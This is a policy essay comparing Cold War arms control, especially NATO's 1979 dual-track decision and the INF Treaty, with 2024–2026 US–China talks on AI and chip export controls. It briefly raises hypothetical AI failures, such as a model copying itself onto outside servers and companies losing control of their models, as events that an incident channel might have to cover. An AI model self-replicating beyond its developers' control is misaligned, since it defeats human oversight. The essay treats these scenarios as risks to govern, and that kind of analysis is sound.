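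The American officials Cooper interviewed had worked on the policy and had reason to think it succeeded, so their view that deployment caused the treaty deserves somewhat less weight. He has better evidence that relative strength affects what governments will accept. In 1967, when the United States had more nuclear weapons, President Johnson proposed a freeze and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and favored a freeze, and Reagan opposed it. If willingness to deal depends this much on who is ahead, the arming track partly determines p.

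Cooper also criticizes a proposal that the United States withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from Europe before negotiating limits on Russia's, because Moscow would then have no reason to offer anything in return. On Kydd's reasoning, the same step could be a costly signal that makes a deal easier. Which is right depends on the rival. A frightened government may be reassured and respond in kind, but an ambitious one will probably accept the concession and wait for another. A government that hedges because it doesn't know which kind of rival it faces therefore lacks the information it needs to choose between keeping the weapons as a bargaining chip and withdrawing them as a signal.

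### Conditions without numbers

In these models, hedging makes sense when misplaced trust would do great harm and arming is fairly safe. A gesture has to be one that a deceiver would lose a lot by making, and inspections must reveal cheating without revealing too much else. The models do not supply the value of p, the chance of a disaster, or the military worth of what inspectors might see, so they cannot show whether a particular case meets these conditions.

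Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from risk, where people know the odds. She studied more than 40 negotiations and found that governments often limit their exposure by keeping agreements narrow and short. Such agreements are easier to reach but tend not to last. She recommends a wider range of terms, such as measures that keep each side informed about the other's forces, so that an agreement can deal with surprises.

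The most important number in the worked example, the chance that arming leads to a disaster with a loss of 500, is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose two advisers agree that p is 0.6 and accept every payoff in the table. If one thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, that adviser should recommend both arming and negotiating, but if the other thinks it is one in a hundred, he or she should recommend negotiating alone.

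## How writers on AI strategy use the Cold War record

A model of hedging depends on accurate estimates of how likely the rival is to keep a deal and how dangerous it is to arm. Writers on AI strategy often take these estimates from the Cold War, and their conclusions vary with the episode they choose. A writer who starts with the secret Soviet biological weapons program will expect China to cheat, while one who starts with the test ban will expect enemies to agree when it suits them both.

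### How rarely 1979 comes up

Four articles published in 2026 disagree about whether Washington should negotiate with Beijing over AI, and none of them mentions the dual-track decision. The main precedents in Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* are the Cuban missile crisis and two 1963 agreements, the test ban and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* cites the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, refers to arms control only in general terms in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* names no Cold War agreement, though its proposed "AI red phone" alludes to the hotline.

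Cooper's advice, which builds on the 1979 decision, is about nuclear weapons rather than AI. He treats the decision as one example of an American habit of arming while negotiating, which he thinks also helped produce the ABM Treaty and START.

The decision may be missing from the AI debate because it is hard to summarize. It took years to carry out, depended on five host countries, and led to a treaty whose causes historians still dispute. The test ban is easier to summarize. But McGuire omits the closest precedent for his own advice, which is to press China and talk to it at the same time, as NATO did with the Soviet Union.

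### A review of 43 works

Other researchers have used many more parts of nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on the nuclear past to give advice about AI. Hatz screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. The review excludes works that barely engage with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only propose extending existing law to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 fall into four groups:

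- **Early development:** Studies of the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early 1950s, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology that failed.
- **International strategy:** Work on arms races, deterrence and nonproliferation, including proposals to control advanced chips somewhat as governments control uranium.
- **International institutions and agreements:** Proposals that often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and sometimes the INF Treaty or START.
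- **Domestic safety regulation:** Lessons from the rules for nuclear power plants on risk limits, liability and accident reports.

The review discusses the INF Treaty but not the 1979 decision. Hickey, one of its authors, draws a technical lesson from the treaty, which is that inspectors need to be able to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

Hatz concludes that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. It provides concepts for thinking about deterrence and stability, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of nuclear technology. Hatz also summarizes a warning that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the analogy. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will probably view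 any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way.

Several of these writers themselves caution that the nuclear age happened only once, that nobody can observe how it would have gone under other policies, and that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz also notes that early works mostly studied the 1940s, while later ones turned to treaties and regulation. He suggests that AI may be changing faster than researchers can settle on the right comparison.

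Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to give advice, so most of the writers already thought the comparison worthwhile. Their work is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that it improves their advice. Hatz also does not check whether the history in the 43 works is accurate.

### Pressure first, then talks

McGuire worked on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and before that on Russian arms control in Trump's first administration. He argues that China wants talks on AI safety mainly to gain access to American technology. He estimates that China was about eight months behind the United States in the spring of 2026. In his view, it had little reason to accept limits because it believed it could catch up. He wants Washington to close the loopholes in its export controls on AI chips and widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. Washington could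 discuss safety with China in the meantime, but it would not discuss the controls.

McGuire expects that if the Chinese government saw itself falling far behind, it would want limits on American AI, even modest ones. He also expects it to keep an agreement, because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish violations. The work Hatz reviewed offers some support for a wide lead. Stafford and colleagues modeled technology races and found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

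In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, McGuire writes that the superpowers made every agreement on strategic weapons either when they were roughly equal or after one of them had decided it could not win. He puts SALT and the test ban in the first group and the INF Treaty in the second. He recommends convincing Beijing that it cannot catch up, so that it prefers an early deal.

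Cooper shares McGuire's view of bargaining but applies it from the opposite position, because in 2025 he thought the United States was losing ground to Russia and China in nuclear weapons. He recommended adding 25 to 50 warheads to existing American missiles and developing new ones, while offering both rivals a treaty with equal limits at or below current American levels. He calls the Cold War version of this approach "arms racing from behind". The approach aims at a balance, and he warns that seeking nuclear superiority would "all but rule out" cooperative arms control.

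McGuire wants the United States to increase its superiority in AI. If Cooper's warning also applies to AI, maximum pressure would make an agreement less likely. McGuire could answer that the Soviet Union signed the late Cold War treaties even though they favored the United States. His case therefore depends on a few years under Gorbachev, while Cooper's warning also fits the 1972 agreements.

A third proposal, in Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), is closer in structure to NATO's. Salib assumes that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to win a deal under which both countries slow down. The threat would come with a promise not to carry it out if China agreed, which a bargaining chip requires. McGuire's export controls come with no such promise, since China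 could not get them lifted by agreeing to anything.

### How the historical claims hold up

McGuire overstates the case in writing that American–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1959 the two countries and ten others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions and military bases on the continent and gives its members a right of inspection. Neither superpower had weapons there, so they gave up little by signing. The two had also stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban, and the halt lasted almost three years.

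The talks before the crisis also laid the groundwork for the agreement that followed it. Khrushchev had already rejected much the same ban, so when he changed his mind in July 1963, the negotiators could settle the text in ten days. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager for an agreement, but they could finish one quickly because officials had kept talking for years without much success. McGuire allows that an AI dialogue might lay similar groundwork, but he gives this possibility less weight than the history supports.

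McGuire's rule about parity is partly right. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1963, so the test ban was a deal between unequal powers, even though its terms were the same for both. But Soviet scientists could keep testing underground, so the ban does not refute his narrower claim that no country has accepted real limits on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up.

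SALT I is a more awkward case for him. He says it preserved parity by not limiting the number of warheads on each missile, since the United States was ahead there. But the Soviet Union soon caught up, and the exemption meant to protect an American advantage came to alarm Americans. A country that leads in AI might likewise regret keeping its best technology out of an agreement.

Neither McGuire nor Cooper claims that strength alone produced the INF Treaty. McGuire says Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race, particularly as American missile defense and precision weapons improved. Cooper relies on interviews with American officials, one of whom recalled that the Soviets "began to get serious in 1985", before Gorbachev took power. Cooper also reports that Amy Woolf, a former analyst for Congress, objected that American spending on weapons was "not the sole cause"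 of successful negotiations and may sometimes have been unnecessary. Woolf and Podvig think Gorbachev's arrival mattered more.

Cooper replies that Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev became leader, and that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring him to power. The first point is correct but is weaker evidence than he suggests, because agreeing to talk conceded nothing about the missiles. Moscow did not offer to remove all its SS-20s from Europe until January 1986, ten months after Gorbachev took office. On the second point, the chief American START negotiator told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted to economic worries. This is useful testimony about a motive, but it does not establish that those worries put Gorbachev in office.

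Cooper writes that the United States proposed abolishing the missiles after talks resumed in 1985, but Reagan had publicly offered this "zero option" in November 1981. The correct date helps Cooper's argument, because Soviet leaders refused the offer when NATO had no new missiles in Europe and accepted it after NATO had deployed them, although by then the Soviet Union also had a new leader.

Cooper's other mistake matters more for AI policy. He says NATO delayed its deployment until 1983 to leave time for negotiation, but according to the American planning papers, the missiles could not have been ready any sooner. A government that announced new chip controls and then held them back for several years while it negotiated would need restraint that NATO did not.

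Some Chinese officials and strategists draw a different lesson from the same events. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists say Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the country's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes raising American–Soviet nuclear cooperation with a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a serious problem for anyone who offers the INF Treaty as a model, because stronger evidence that American pressure forced Moscow to settle gives Beijing more reason to avoid a similar settlement.

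### The rival that feels cornered

McGuire rejects the idea of waiting for an AI disaster to frighten China into cooperating, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers. He does not consider whether maximum pressure could help cause such a crisis. His article leaves out the war scare of 1983, when American pressure was high and some Soviet air units prepared to use nuclear weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes this danger seriously. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Ferguson thinks China, without a comparable model, might consider "getting its retaliation in first". He points to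 Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could try to gain control of the factories without invading, for example by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports.

Ferguson calls for a rapid move to a new détente, based on AI arms control, to avoid an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. He also compares the leading American AI companies to Mafia families fighting over the narcotics trade, and expects that less rivalry between the superpowers would reduce the rivalry among the companies too.

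The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly, which supports part of Ferguson's argument. But in June 1948 it began an eleven-month blockade of West Berlin, contesting access to a vulnerable place in much the way he imagines for Taiwan. This suggests that a country behind in the most important weapon may still take risks elsewhere. Détente supports the comparison less well, because both superpowers spent the 1970s building weapons that SALT did not limit, such as the Soviet SS-20.

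Ferguson and McGuire both treat China as a close and determined competitor. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues instead that people who think a slower American pace would let China win overestimate what China can do. Vagle compares their fear to the alarm of 1959 to 1961 over Soviet missiles that did not exist. The warning is fair, but American analysts soon made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet missile buildup of the 1960s, so the missile gap cannot settle how capable China is.

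*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. In Hatz's summary, each power would be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, which might deter both from trying to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. The proposal is attractive because neither side would have to trust the other or admit its inspectors.

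Under mutual assured destruction, governments threatened to retaliate after an attack, which would usually be obvious. Under an AI equivalent based on sabotage, they would have to act before a rival succeeded, so each would need to judge from outside how close the other was. The KGB tried something similar with RYaN, its program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, and collected alarming reports that its own officers did not believe. American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders never accepted mutual assured destruction, so Washington could not assume that Beijing would accept a version for AI.

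### Refusing treaties altogether

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. They also expect limits to slow the leader and help China catch up. A treaty can cap missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They therefore recommend that the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people. They cite estimates that American and allied control of these inputs may last five to ten years.

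The article's first historical example is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War had imposed on it. Other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. This shows that a treaty without enforcement can fail, which supporters of arms control would probably accept. The second example is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which later helped countries build weapons. Because the program spread a technology rather than limiting one, it is a better argument against sharing AI than against restricting it. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that contains this second example.

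Dodge and Hochberg claim that verification is almost impossible against an adversary. They leave out the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which fits their case better than either of their examples. The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with their claim, since inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy the banned missiles. Russia later broke the treaty, after the right to inspect had expired.

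They call computing power impossible to inspect or cap, yet they want export controls strict enough to cover cloud services and chips already in use. To enforce such controls, American officials would need to know where many of the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what an inspector would want to know.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. It proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

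### Talking without trust

Sullivan wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and to hold regular, senior-level talks with China about its dangers. He says that superpowers have managed dangerous technologies through arms control before, "including at the very height of the Cold War". But the main agreements came when tensions were easing, in 1963, 1972 and 1987. When tensions were worst, negotiations tended to break down, as the missile talks did in November 1983.

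Smaller contacts lasted better. Washington and Moscow were still exchanging private complaints about leaks from underground nuclear tests in the mid-1980s. This supports Sullivan's view that direct contact between governments is worth having even if modest at first. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also think the United States and China have plenty to discuss, although neither is ready to slow down.

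The Center for American Progress would go further and put slowing AI development on the agenda. Its report, written for talks planned for September 2026, argues that the two governments need to understand the risk of losing control of AI but do not need to trust each other. In 1960, Schelling made much the same argument about surprise attack. The report also suggests that fear of a badly controlled American model could give the Chinese Communist Party a selfish reason to cooperate. It proposes that both countries define what counts as a "genuine security threat", set up the red phone, and publish their research on keeping AI under control.

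Cold War experience suggests that some safety research is hard to share. Jeffrey Ding, in a study that Hatz reviews, examined American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies may find it easy to publish general findings about AI control, but they will probably find it hard to publish methods that reveal how they build their best models.

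The leaks from nuclear tests also suggest a risk in the red phone, because the two governments kept their complaints about them private. If Washington and Beijing reported AI accidents to each other privately, they might become safer while the public learned less. British diplomats in 1978 also feared that negotiations would give allies an excuse not to deploy missiles, a concern the report overlooks when it claims that serious talks have "little downside." McGuire could raise the same concern about export controls.

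*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification to recommend starting the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. The test ban talks, which Daley also begins with, are a good argument for this, because more open technical work might have corrected the inflated American earthquake estimates sooner.

Anthropic's public position comes closest to combining NATO's two tracks. In a May 2026 statement quoted by Ferguson, the company urged the United States to keep chips from China and "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it called for a multilateral system of AI arms control. Later that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and told CBS News that he had "a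 hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Alex Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war while denying that he is doing so.

The two positions are compatible, as they were for NATO, but Beijing has reason to distrust the combination. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. If both countries slowed down equally after the United States had secured a lead of a year or two, the United States would keep its lead. Soviet leaders complained similarly in 1980 that NATO wanted to negotiate cuts in their missiles while it prepared its own.

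## What the record of US–China talks on AI shows so far

The US government already talks to China about the dangers of AI while restricting its access to advanced chips. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. On the same day, the US government published a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. This combination looks like NATO's in 1979, except that NATO told Moscow which missiles it wanted to limit, while Washington has not publicly proposed any limit on the AI models that either country builds.

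### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed at a summit the previous November. American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their country's technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

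When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide any way to check whether either country keeps to this. The statement was probably easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted to leave that decision to a machine.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but the Chinese government was slow to confirm a date. When a reporter asked on 7 September about talks expected within weeks, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

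The first session took place later that month during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had conducted the Geneva talks. Moving AI into trade negotiations makes it easier for Chinese officials to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, a bargain McGuire wants Washington to avoid. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

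Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents had reached no formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents. The two governments then published separate statements committing themselves to the dialogue and to a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but adds that the governments also agreed to sign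 a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the administration's main public voice on the talks, said he expected the two sides would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

In a television interview after Shenzhen, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A little later he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets within an operation that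 a general had approved.

The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, states that Xi called for communication to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so the wording is not evidence of a new commitment. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi applies the idea of stability to the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement, whereas Schelling and Halperin applied it to the nuclear balance.

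Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods or a separate meeting of AI officials, so it is unclear whether the round promised for November took place, apart from the presidents' conversation, which lasted about an hour. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have published few details about it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

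The Cold War agreements were more specific. The hotline memorandum that American and Soviet negotiators signed in June 1963 named the cities its cable would run through. The September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a better precedent for AI. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Officials on both sides therefore knew roughly which events to report.

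No comparably precise terms are public for AI. The September statements do not make clear whether Beijing had to report a model that copied itself onto outside servers, or a criminal gang's use of a Chinese model for a cyberattack. Even precise terms would not guarantee honest reports, as Moscow showed when it denied the 1965 leak from an underground test.

### Chip controls as the arming track

The Biden administration began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them in October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it allowed the sales again in July. That December Trump agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200.

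The rule of November 2026 is a tightening. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in a release by BIS (2026), said it would stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the main changes are these:

- **Remote access:** Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to data centers that offer "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
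- **More countries:** Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require a license, with an exception for many American companies operating there.
- **Chip factories:** Manufacturers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls when its designer is not on an American list of approved or authorized firms.

The rule's timing may have had more to do with Washington than with the summit. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and lawyers expected Congress to examine how chips were reaching China.

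The H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". McGuire estimated a much shorter American lead of about eight months, but he was referring to AI models. A country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models if its companies rent foreign chips, use their own more efficiently or copy others' work. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the agencies are right, chip controls alone cannot preserve the lead, because distillation lets a company benefit from the computing power a rival used to train its model.

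### How the policy compares with 1979

Washington is now offering Beijing an exchange of information, whereas NATO in 1979 proposed equal, verified ceilings on a class of missiles. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Shenzhen gathering, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

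In Cooper's Cold War examples, the side that was ahead wanted a freeze, but in AI the United States is ahead and is the more reluctant side, at least in public. But Xi has called for coordination rather than a freeze, so he has not offered to have China stop catching up.

NATO's missiles could not be ready before 1983, so negotiators had a deadline, with four years to prevent the deployment. A chip control, by contrast, begins to hurt China as soon as it takes effect. BIS announced the November rule on the 15th, and the government published it four days later. The only fixed date in the US–China talks is 10 January 2027, when a truce over tariffs and other trade measures expires.

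NATO linked its two tracks by saying that it might deploy fewer missiles if the talks produced results. Bessent denied such a link for AI, saying that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

American officials have nevertheless traded chip controls for other things. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal to obtain rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude that the controls are negotiable, but in exchange for rare earths rather than restraint in AI. NATO had a separate committee for each track. In Washington, the Treasury is central to both, since the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" that department and the National Security Council. The lack of a link between the tracks is therefore probably a choice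 rather than the result of poor coordination.

**Agreement among allies.** In mid-November the United States and nine other countries signed a document on AI. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), a China News Service report, calls it an agreement on supply chains, while *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, calls it a declaration. Asked whether it would affect the Shenzhen summit, Mao said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles.

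An agreement about supplies could support the arming track, but it does not set a common position on what to ask of China. NATO's members argued for months over the terms of their offer to Moscow, whereas the American and Chinese governments have arranged the AI talks between themselves. Some of the countries that would have to bear the burdens of American policy are also its targets. Thailand, for example, is a US treaty ally, and buyers there now face the new license requirement.

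The United States therefore has two policies toward China on AI but not a dual-track strategy in NATO's sense. China cannot get the controls eased by accepting limits on AI, because Washington has not said which limits it would want.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see arms control

China's government has long refused to join American and Russian nuclear limits, arguing that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. But in Shenzhen, Xi joined Trump and Russian president Vladimir Putin for their first three-way meeting, which covered nuclear arms. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might be a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op".

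Chinese diplomats have accepted limits on the use of AI more readily than limits on its development. At United Nations talks in 2018, they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. China's 2023 AI initiative defends every country's right to develop AI and condemns "technological monopolies". One would expect this position from a country that is behind, because it gives up little by promising not to misuse a technology but might never catch up if it promised not to build it. Soviet negotiators took a similar position on MIRVs in 1970.

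McGuire attributes to Chinese military strategists the belief that arms control weakened the Soviet Union, but that belief is harder to document from Chinese sources. Xi's best-known explanation of the Soviet collapse, from a speech to party officials in December 2012, instead blames the Communist Party's loss of faith in its ideals and of control over the army. A leader who thinks Gorbachev brought about the collapse by loosening the party's control is unlikely to admire the way he overruled his generals to get the INF Treaty, though Xi was not passing judgment on the treaty itself.

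Some Chinese scholars view cooperation more favorably. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua, joined Western colleagues in a statement calling for international red lines. One of these would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. The signatories said that coordination between scientists and governments had helped prevent nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, nearly the opposite of the lesson McGuire reports from the strategists.

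Yao and Zhang were not speaking for their government, but scholars at a leading state university seldom campaign openly for something the party has ruled out. Their statement therefore suggests that such limits were at least open to discussion in Beijing, though it does not show that anyone in the leadership had agreed to them.

### Reading intentions from the talks

The available record of the AI talks consists only of public statements, speeches and interviews, whereas historians of the 1979 decision can compare what American officials told the public with what they wrote to one another. NATO's secret papers include reasons for the missiles that the alliance played down in its communiqué, and internal papers from 2026 may contain similar surprises about both governments.

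Xi may keep talking because he is worried about AI, or because he wants chips, lower tariffs or time to catch up. The talks so far do not show which, because they have not required any significant concession from China. The November rule was a small test. Soviet negotiators left Geneva in 1983 when NATO's missiles arrived, but Xi met Trump on the day the rule was published and spoke warmly of their relationship. This suggests that new chip controls need not end the talks. It is weaker evidence that Xi cares about AI safety, since he was also hosting a summit of Pacific leaders and had trade issues to settle.

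Officials in Beijing have the same difficulty reading American intentions. An administration would tighten chip controls and agree to talks that required no concessions from it whether it hoped to stay ahead forever or planned to propose limits later from a stronger position.

By Kydd's reasoning, only an action that a deceiver would avoid could distinguish between these possibilities. The incident channel could eventually provide one if a government used it to report a serious failure in one of its own models. Doing so would mean admitting a weakness and perhaps revealing how the model worked, so a government that wanted the channel only for show, or to complain about the other side's accidents, would have good reason to keep the failure to itself.

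## Where frontier AI differs from nuclear missiles

The missile dispute of 1979 had no close equivalent to a company losing control of its own AI model, a failure that a government might one day report through the new incident channel. Frontier AI also differs from missiles in how fast it changes, how easily anyone can count or destroy it, who builds it, and what a lead in it might be worth. Some of these differences rule out copying NATO's decision, while others only change what governments would have to negotiate.

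### Four years against seven months

NATO's offer left almost four years for talks before the first missiles arrived. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead". A negotiation as long as NATO's would last nearly seven times Finke's estimate of the lead, and the models that prompted it would be obsolete before it ended. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise the same objection, that nuclear weapons developed over decades but AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

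The size of the lead, however, only limits how long the United States could hold back alone. If both countries stopped training larger models at the same time, the gap between them need not close. Negotiators could also limit things that change more slowly than models, such as data centers. According to Finke, developers plan to take at least a year to build the largest new ones, although one frontier facility went up in about four months. Much of the work can also come before a formal negotiation, as it did for the test ban, whose text took ten days to negotiate after years of talks.

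### What inspectors could count

Missiles are physical objects, but INF Treaty inspectors still needed an instrument to identify some of them. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked identical from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each missile. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. Researchers can test what a model does, and some study its internal computations, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that experts would all accept the results as conclusive.

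Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are so mixed together that inspectors could not check one without learning about the other. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. While an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's army, one with full access to a leading AI model might learn secrets of both its armed forces and its most valuable companies.

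The best reply is to count chips instead of measuring capabilities. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of advanced chips, housed in buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed office would check records from the chips against inventories and other evidence, and would ask for access if something did not match. Each country would have warning of the other's large training runs, but the agreement would not limit how capable a model could be.

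Vaynman and Volpe also give a historical reason to think governments can shrink the dead zone. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed intercontinental missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground so they could carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody had done it to help inspectors. Governments could similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware, but that would do little about a dangerous model that was entirely civilian.

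Counting chips also measures the computation that goes into a model, not the model's capability. With better algorithms, a company can get a more capable model from the same computation. Some models also improve when they use more computation on each answer after training, which a limit on training would miss. Daley therefore accepts computing power only as a temporary measure. SALT I had the same weakness because it counted launchers but not warheads.

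### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

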